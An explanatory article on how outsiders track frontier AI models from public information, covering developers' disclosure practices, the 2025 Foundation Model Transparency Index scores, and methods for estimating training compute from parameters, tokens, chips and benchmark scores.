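# Tracking AI model trends from public information, and the case for transparency reports

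## What is public about an AI model, and who uses it to follow the field?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish only part of what they know about them. Outsiders who want to follow the field collect whatever is public, from research papers and test results to satellite pictures of data centres, and combine it into estimates and trend lines. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, keeps some of the largest open databases of this kind.

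### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The company or group that trains the model is its developer. During training, the model produces an output, and an automatic procedure measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next output.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and picks up most of its general knowledge. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Later stages prepare the model for particular kinds of work. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one such stage, reinforcement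 learning (RL). The model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scores the result, and the training procedure changes the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it is trained on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 300 billion training tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters.

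Parameter counts have since become harder to interpret. Many recent models contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters in total but uses only about 13 billion for any one token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active count, while the memory needed to hold the model depends on the total. A total in the trillions is therefore a poor guide to a model's training compute without the active count.

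A benchmark, such as MMLU, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, such as a certain benchmark score. It rises as training methods, data and model designs improve.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2020 an outsider could learn most of the basic facts about a leading model by reading one paper. Brown and colleagues gave the dimensions of eight versions of GPT-3, named the type of chip, and broke the training data down by source. A filtered copy of the web archive Common Crawl made up 60% of the mix and Wikipedia 3%. They also reported that a bug in their filter had left some test material in the training data. Trackers could copy the figures, as Stanford University's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) did when it compared GPT-3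 with its predecessor GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

Three years later this was no longer possible. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers test results at length, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and the earlier GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. But OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it would share more with third parties who could help it weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. One chart plots loss against training compute, but OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 and showed the smaller models as fractions of it, so readers could see the shape of the curve but not the absolute amounts of compute.

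Staff were no more exact in conversation. Jakub Pachocki, then a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Fortune (2023) that greater size and more data seemed to be part of the reason for GPT-4's improved accuracy, and outsiders learned little more than that. One attempt to work backwards, in *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), used the published chart and an assumed scaling law to estimate roughly 28 trillion training tokens. The largest training set that any developer had reported by then held 1.4 trillion, so the estimate is perhaps better evidence of the chart's limits than of how GPT-4 was trained.

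Other developers kept publishing. Those that release open-weight models let anyone download the parameters, and they often add a technical report. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the parameter count of the larger of its two models (1.6 trillion, with 49 billion active), the number of training tokens (33 trillion), and the number and width of its layers. Its section on pretraining leaves out how many chips the company used and for how long. The American start-up Arcee AI did disclose those details for its Trinity model, which it trained on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips over 33 days for about $20 million, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. The French company Mistral has also released the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

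Developers usually leave out some of the information about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe. *K2-Horizon*, which appeared a few months later, is an exception. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data along with the training logs, code and 380 intermediate versions of its six models. So it is feasible to fully disclose a capable model, although a university group has less to lose by doing so than a company whose income depends on staying ahead of competitors.

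### Where outsiders look now

The main public document for a leading closed model is now the system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers biological and chemical risks, cyber capabilities, behaviour as an autonomous agent and the model's ability to speed up AI research. System cards describe in detail what a model can do but include very little about what went into it. Anthropic describes the training data for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data. The training-data summary required by the European Union's AI Act provides some further detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers both the types and quantities of data. System cards can also change after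 release, so a careful reader records the version. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and within a week had revised its account of how it tested the model's alignment and what those tests could not establish.

Open weights allow a more direct check, because anyone can inspect the files. Mo and Wu (2026) report in *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* that the Chinese company published the weights and a technical report when it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses the published configuration file to describe the model's structure. The model has 93 layers, of which 69 use a form of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones) that needs less computation, and 24 use attention that can cover the whole text. The files cannot show how many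 tokens the model was trained on, or on how many chips.

Once customers can pay to use a closed model, its price and speed hint at its size, since a model with more active parameters costs more to run. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but its parameter count, architecture and training methods remain undisclosed, as *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* notes. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observed that Opus 5 was faster than Fable 5 at half the price, and suspected that its size helped to explain why it was weaker at the most complex cyberattacks. His guess is reasonable, but price is weak evidence of size because companies also set prices to win customers.

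Paid access, or a download, also lets outsiders run their own tests, which matters because developers choose which results to advertise. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 was competitive with Fable 5 at one specialised programming task. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports more mixed results from independent testers. Arena.ai ranked K3 first at building web interfaces and Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis found it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

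Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits, and estimates chip sales for the major vendors. By its estimate, the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and computing capacity equivalent to roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Outsiders can use figures like these to work out the most computing a company could do, but not how it divides that capacity between training, research and serving customers. Securities filings can reveal revenue, spending and long-term contracts for computing, but seldom the cost of a single model.

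Executives' remarks sometimes fill gaps in the public information. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Readers can't calculate the total training compute from this without knowing how long the training run lasted. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave more useful information in early December 2026, when he wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese-language article that reported this, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), also covers a larger change. On November 22 Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, and Anthropic published its own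 two weeks later.

Public information about AI models varies in quality, and trackers use leaks only as a last resort. Epoch AI's database of models shows how a tracker can use this material while being open about its reliability. Epoch AI copies figures from publications where it can, estimates others and labels each record by confidence. A "Confident" record should be right within a factor of 3 and a "Likely" one within a factor of 10. "Speculative" records, some of which rest on leaks or on phrases like "months" of training, may be off by a factor of 30 in either direction, so the highest plausible value is 900 times the lowest. Many fields are empty, and of the 3,731 models in the database, 64% have a parameter count, 38% have a figure for training compute, 23% for the number of chips and 15% for the training time.

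### Who uses the trends

Forecasters extend trend lines to estimate when AI might reach a given level of ability. Developers do this internally with much better data. For example, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Outsiders have fewer data points and wider margins of error.

Lawmakers need the trends to decide which models their rules should cover. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. That definition is hard to write into a statute, so some laws use training compute instead, with thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. Rijo (2026) argues in *Explaining frontier model* that compute is easy to count and hard to fake. That is true for the developer, who has the logs, but much less true for an outsider looking at a closed model.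 A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI extrapolated past growth and projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator with a small staff would want to know that before choosing a threshold.

Safety researchers use the trends to estimate how much time remains to build tests and safeguards, and to see whether a new model exceeds expectations. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for a similar reason. He proposed that developers agree on a limit for pretraining loss and keep to it until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. Nobody could check such an agreement without knowing the losses.

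Investors have money at stake on the same questions. Training Trinity used about half the venture capital Arcee AI had raised, and Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the New Carlisle site at $35 billion. Whether spending on this scale pays off depends partly on how long a lead lasts. Mozilla puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, a short lead for a company that has to earn back the cost of a data centre.

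"AI progress" covers three questions: what went into a model, what it can do, and how fast each of those is changing. These groups often speak of it as one quantity, but the answer to one question can be a poor guide to another. For GPT-4, the public had exam scores but no information about inputs. DeepSeek's later report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that activates at most 16 billion parameters per token and performs on a par with the company's V4-Pro, which activates 49 billion. Anyone who tracked progress by active parameters alone would have recorded a decline. Measuring a rate of change also requires a series of dated measurements. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and Fable 5 scored 161. On their own, these scores show only that the two models are about equally capable. thezvi could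 call Opus 5 the first Opus model on a new, higher trend line only because Anthropic had plotted it against its predecessors.

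## Which facts do developers publish, and which do they withhold?

Developers publish far more about what their models can do than about what went into them. The best evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compiled since 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which companies build other products.) The team announced the third and latest edition in December 2025 in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Stanford's AI Index team was still using its figures in April 2026, as Help Net Security reported in *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

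### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, including data, compute and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its size, test results and risks. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model and how the company monitors that use.

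Every indicator comes with a scoring rule and a sample answer. To earn the point for training compute, a company has to give a total for all stages of training, precise to one significant figure, and explain how it measured or estimated the number. For hardware, it has to give the type and number of chips it used for that particular model. A description of the chips it generally uses isn't enough.

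The team asked 23 companies for a transparency report on their flagship model as of May 2025. Seven agreed to provide one: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, the team wrote the reports itself from official documents, using an AI agent to help search. It did not count leaks or press reports. Two team members scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores. Many sent corrections or new information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

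A company can earn a point without revealing the requested fact. It usually gets the point if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure, or that only its cloud provider has the information. It also gets the point if it says that the question does not apply, for example because it used no customer data.

### What the 2025 scores show

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The better-known developers scored much lower: Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14.

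On average, companies earned 27% of the upstream points, 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points. They did best on information they have a legal or commercial reason to publish. For example, all 13 provided terms of use and a change log. They did worst on the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, averaging 15%. They averaged 25% on usage data and 26% on compute.

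The table lists the upstream and model indicators that matter most for tracking. The counts for training time, hardware and model size are worked out from Wan and colleagues' subtotals and descriptions.

| Fact | Question | Companies that scored (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | "Is the amount of compute used in the model's final training run disclosed?" | 2: IBM, Writer |
| Compute including experiments | "Is the amount of compute used to build the model, including experiments, disclosed?" | 2: IBM, Writer |
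| Training time | "Is the amount of time required to build the model disclosed?" | 3: DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Hardware | For the main training hardware, "is the amount and type of hardware disclosed?" | 4: AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Model size | "Are all basic model properties disclosed?" | 6: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Amount of training data | "Is the size of the data used in building the model disclosed?" | 5: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
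| Cost | "What is the cost of building the model?" | 2: IBM, Writer |

A single indicator covers five basic properties of a model (its size, architecture, components, input types and output types), and a company must disclose all five to earn the point. Six companies did. Five of them had released their model's weights, so anyone could have worked out the size from the files. The sixth, Writer, was the only one to earn the point among the eight developers whose flagship models were closed.

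The developers whose models probably used the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, disclosed the least about it. OpenAI and Anthropic scored on none of the nine compute indicators. Google and xAI each scored on one, for disclosing that they owned the computers themselves.

Usage is almost as hard to track. One of the five indicators is whether a company discloses usage statistics by geography across all forms of downstream use. Others cover the amount of usage and the kinds of task. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic had published an analysis of one million consumer conversations, which shows what people use Claude for but not the total volume. Writer earned all five usage points, yet Writer and IBM both said they lack information from their business customers about how much those customers use the models and for what.

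Test results are the main exception to the secrecy. Twelve of the 13 companies published them at release, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately reported how much of the test material was also in its training data. A model can score well on questions it has already seen, so a high score may overstate its ability.

### How much of the fall reflects behaviour?

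The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. The team changed its methods before each of the last two averages, and the list of companies also changed, so these figures alone don't show that developers opened up for a year and then became secretive again.

The first edition covered ten companies, and the lowest score was 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The team had searched for public information itself. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators for 14 developers, but asked the companies to submit reports. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the rise in scores. The improvement was real because this information had not been public before, but it depended on companies' willingness to fill in a long questionnaire.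 The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

About two-thirds of the 17-point fall in 2025 comes from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only 5 to 6 points. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and four others lost fewer than 10 each, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and the companies that dropped out of the index had scored above average in 2024.

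Even the remaining 5 or 6 points are hard to interpret, because the team changed or replaced most of the indicators. Nine stayed the same, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 were new. Several became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in the later stages of training. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

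Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, had also stopped writing their own reports. Reports by the team scored about half as high as those by companies, partly because a company can reveal facts no outsider could find. Anthropic could therefore have lost its 5 points without changing what it told the public. Mistral's loss has a more obvious explanation, which is that its flagship changed from an open-weight model in 2024, Mistral 7B, to a closed one in 2025, Mistral Medium 3.

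Individual facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a change in behaviour. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A year later it gave neither figure for its new model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues also see a step back in Meta's switch from reporting the number of chips (16,000 Nvidia A100s) to reporting total chip-hours (7.38 million on H100s). But chip-hours are more useful for tracking compute, because they include how long the chips ran.

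Some of the largest developers became more secretive between 2024 and 2025, while two smaller ones became much more open. The drop from 58 to 40 exaggerates the trend across the industry.

### Two company reports compared

In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned all 34 upstream points. It reported training Granite 3.0 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 12 trillion tokens using 768 Nvidia H100s. It estimated that the training took 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP and showed its calculation, which multiplied 832,102 chip-hours by a measured speed of 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP per chip-hour.

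IBM also disclosed figures that outsiders can almost never estimate. Developing the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took 5.30 × 10^24 FLOP, more than nine times the compute of the final run for the 8B model. Only 16% of the family's compute went to pretraining, while 37% went to finding the right mixture of data. IBM put the cost of the 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. It named its largest public datasets and the companies that had licensed data to it, and estimated that about 80% of its non-code documents were in English.

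With this much detail, a reader can check the numbers against each other. At IBM's assumed price of $2.25 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost about $1.9 million, which fits the stated $2 million. But IBM wrote that training took 120 days, while 768 chips running continuously would get through 832,102 chip-hours in about 45. Long interruptions or a period when fewer chips were in use, for example, could explain the difference, but the report gives no explanation, and IBM earned the point anyway.

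Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI earned 1 of the 34 upstream points, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. It answered "Not disclosed" for compute, training time, hardware, compute provider, amount of data and cost.

When OpenAI answered an upstream question, the answer was usually too vague to score. It described the training data as "diverse datasets" that included public, licensed and user-provided information. Asked about the stages of training, it quoted its launch announcement, which mentioned an order of magnitude more training compute for reinforcement learning. That figure is a clue about the direction of OpenAI's research, but readers can't convert it to FLOP because, like the compute axis on the GPT-4 chart, it is a multiple of an unknown number.

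OpenAI disclosed much more about o3's results. It reported that the model solved 71% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and averaged 88.8% on MMLU across 13 languages. It also earned points for listing the risks it had considered and publishing its tests for them. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal about o3's abilities but nothing definite about its inputs.

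The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had much more to lose by disclosing its training compute. IBM's 8B model used less than twice as much training compute as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. IBM's competitors would learn little from that figure, whereas every other frontier developer would have been interested in the figure for o3.

### The reasons developers give

Developers cite competition most openly as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic said that it withheld proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators to protect its competitive advantages. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google gave the most detailed argument, saying that the number of FLOP, combined with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the data, could help competitors work out its methods.

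This is plausible, since a competitor that knows how a successful model was put together can skip some expensive experiments. But DeepSeek and Alibaba have published model and data sizes while competing with American developers, so they evidently consider the disadvantage acceptable. Google's argument is also mainly about the combination of facts, so it is a much weaker objection to publishing one rounded total for training compute, which is all the compute indicator requires.

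Outsiders suggest copyright as a reason for withholding training data more than the companies do. Wan and colleagues argue that lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case, Bartz v. Anthropic. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) attributes the secrecy to developers wanting a competitive advantage and wanting to avoid liability. The paper also reviews five of the training-data summaries that EU law requires, mostly from small open-source teams, and finds that four met the standard. As of March 2026, it found no summaries from the leading developers. Since small teams can produce adequate summaries, the effort required is probably not what stops the leading developers.

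The scores also fit the copyright explanation. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, even though the press has reported on many licensing deals. But fear of copyright suits can't explain why developers withhold their compute or the number of their chips, since those figures would be of little use to an author suing over a book.

Google also gave security as a reason. It said that attackers who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them, and that technical details could make it easier to reverse-engineer its models and find weaknesses. These risks are possible, but the answers that Wan and colleagues quote include no case of a disclosure leading to either. Google and Anthropic have both withheld other facts on security grounds, yet both described how they protect model weights from theft in enough detail to earn a point. They seem to accept that a general description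 can be safe even on a sensitive subject. Publishing an exact list of data sources would be riskier than publishing a total number of tokens, so the case for secrecy should be judged separately for each.

Some explanations were more mundane. Google cited the lack of a standard method for measuring environmental effects. Of the companies that declined to take part at all, one said its team was too busy and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

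Many developers may have little to gain from openness. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of the risk when they build a product on a model, so they have reason to ask where its data came from. The sample is small, and one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39, but the difference suggests that developers disclose more when their customers want the information.

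### What a point is worth

The team checks whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. IBM's 120 days of training is one result. Another is that the team scored IBM for Granite 3.3, though many of the answers, including those on compute and cost, describe Granite 3.0. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the index, has partnerships with IBM and Google. The team says these did not affect the scores, and it publishes the full reports, so readers can judge the answers for themselves.

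A company's total score is also a poor guide to how useful its disclosures are for tracking. Each indicator counts equally, so describing a whistleblower policy earns as much as disclosing training compute. Anthropic scored 14 points more than DeepSeek, largely because it published more about risks, monitoring and rules for users. But DeepSeek earned four of the nine compute points and Anthropic none, and DeepSeek also disclosed the size of its model and of its training data. Although a safety researcher might prefer Anthropic's disclosures, DeepSeek's are much more useful for estimating training compute.

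The 100 indicators also omit pretraining loss. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are among the most informative either company has released in years, but would probably not have earned them a point.

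## How is training compute estimated from public information?

Most developers don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders must estimate it. They can count the arithmetic operations that training requires, or estimate how many the developer's chips performed. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* reports that OpenAI researchers used both approaches in 2018. In 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set them out as general formulas. When a developer keeps the inputs to both formulas secret, outsiders use indirect evidence such as test scores, prices and the company's total number of chips.

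### Counting the operations

For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual rule is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by a number passing through the network and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass then calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. It takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP per parameter, because each layer needs one calculation to adjust its own parameters and another to pass the error back to the layer before it. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

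For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues reported 3.14 × 10^23, but they used the same rule with a slightly more exact parameter count, so their figure doesn't independently confirm the estimate. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. For that model, the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 120 times as much as GPT-3.

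The rule is a shortcut for adding up the operations layer by layer. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database of models, works through the longer method for the original Transformer, the 2017 Google model whose design most language models still follow. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token, and including the backward pass triples that. Google trained the model for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, so the total is about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is over a third too high. Most of the difference comes from parameters that store a list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, which the model looks up instead of multiplying by. These make up a much smaller share of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the shortcut works better there. Very long texts cause an underestimate,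 because attention then needs extra arithmetic that the parameter count doesn't reflect.

For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, the rule uses the active parameter count, because the other parameters do no arithmetic for that token. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistakenly using its total of 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, or 33 times as much, and put the model above the legal thresholds in both the European Union (10^25) and California (10^26). Its pretraining compute is actually just below the EU threshold, and later training equal to about 3% of that compute would take the total over it.

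### Working from the chips

The second formula needs no information about the model itself:

**training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30% for language models when nothing better is known. Peak speed depends on the number format, since chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the format can double or halve the compute estimate.

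The training compute estimate for ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model, relies on guesses about number format and utilisation. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model for roughly 2,500 V100-days (one V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day). Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%. This gives 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

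For a well-documented model, we can check one formula against the other. Epoch AI's *Records* does this for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained for 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second per chip and a utilisation of 40%, the hardware formula gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting operations for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 9% more. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because developers rarely publish their utilisation. Its database has a utilisation figure for only 63 of its 3,731 models.

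For GPT-4, OpenAI published neither the parameter count nor the number of tokens. The hardware estimate rests on leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Taking 95 days, or about 8.2 million seconds, and a utilisation of one-third gives:

25,000 × 8.2 million × 312 trillion × 1/3 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

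The table shows how the answer moves when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 100 days | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 20,000 chips | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 30,000 chips | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 50% utilisation | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| H100 chips instead of A100s | 6.8 × 10^25 |

Varying the length of the run within the leaked range hardly changes the estimate, but varying utilisation changes it a good deal. The last row assumes H100s, which are not a realistic possibility for a model trained in 2022, to show how a wrong guess about the chip would affect an estimate for a newer model.

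Without that row, the results differ by less than a factor of 2. Yet Epoch AI grades its own GPT-4 estimate as "Speculative", meaning it could be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction. That range is much wider because it allows for the possibility that the leak is wrong, while the calculations in the table are based on the leak being broadly right.

Even without a leak, physical evidence can sometimes narrow the range. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate of its size to conclude that OpenAI had probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. That gives a range of 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days, a factor of 4.6, which doesn't include the uncertainty about utilisation.

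### When the inputs are secret

Benchmark scores offer another way to estimate a closed model's training compute. Epoch AI takes models whose scores and training compute are both known, and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark to show how scores rise with compute. For a model with unknown compute, it uses these curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's scores. Using many benchmarks makes the result less dependent on any one test. As a check, Epoch AI leaves out some scores and sees whether the estimates remain reasonable.

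The main weakness is that developers differ in algorithmic efficiency. One with better training methods can reach the same score with less compute, so a curve based on less efficient models will give too high an estimate. Epoch AI tried to limit this error in its study of leading 2024 models by using only models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better. But nobody can directly measure a closed model's efficiency without knowing its compute, which is the number to be estimated. Sam McCandlish's statement that people overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models is consistent with this error.

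Anyone studying how test scores depend on compute has to exclude compute estimates that were inferred from test scores, or the argument becomes circular. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these estimates out.

Price and serving speed are weaker clues. tmychow reports in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that Epoch AI has used both to approximate model size. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Lockwood thinks in *GPT 4.5* that these prices probably reflect the model's size. But GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much for input and 10 times as much for output, so even if price tracks size, the prices give only a range. Even with the exact size, one would still have to guess the number of training tokens to estimate compute.

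A company's total computing capacity sets an upper bound on any single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this capacity for five developers at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. The central estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The interval for DeepMind is especially wide, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

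These totals are estimates too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the figure for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that power into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales of each chip type and the electricity each type needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which is close to the power-based estimate. Anthropic's total is less certain because it depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, or about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, and notes that OpenAI's figure for a competitor could be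 biased.

The hardware formula can turn a total like this into an upper limit on the compute used in a single training run. If OpenAI had devoted all 1.74 million H100-equivalents to one 90-day run, using 16-bit numbers at one-third of peak speed, the run would have used about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. No company would do this, because it would have to stop serving customers and running experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, which would lower the limit to about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The chips are also spread over many sites, and training one model across several sites is less efficient. Outsiders can keep lowering the limit, but only by making more assumptions about how the company works.

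Upper bounds are most useful for ruling out very large estimates. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them and probably more. Transformer concluded that one such run would have used around half the company's chips for three months, which Josh You said "would be pretty irresponsible". This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI did a run that large then, but it does little to help choose between estimates of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

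### Epoch AI's model database

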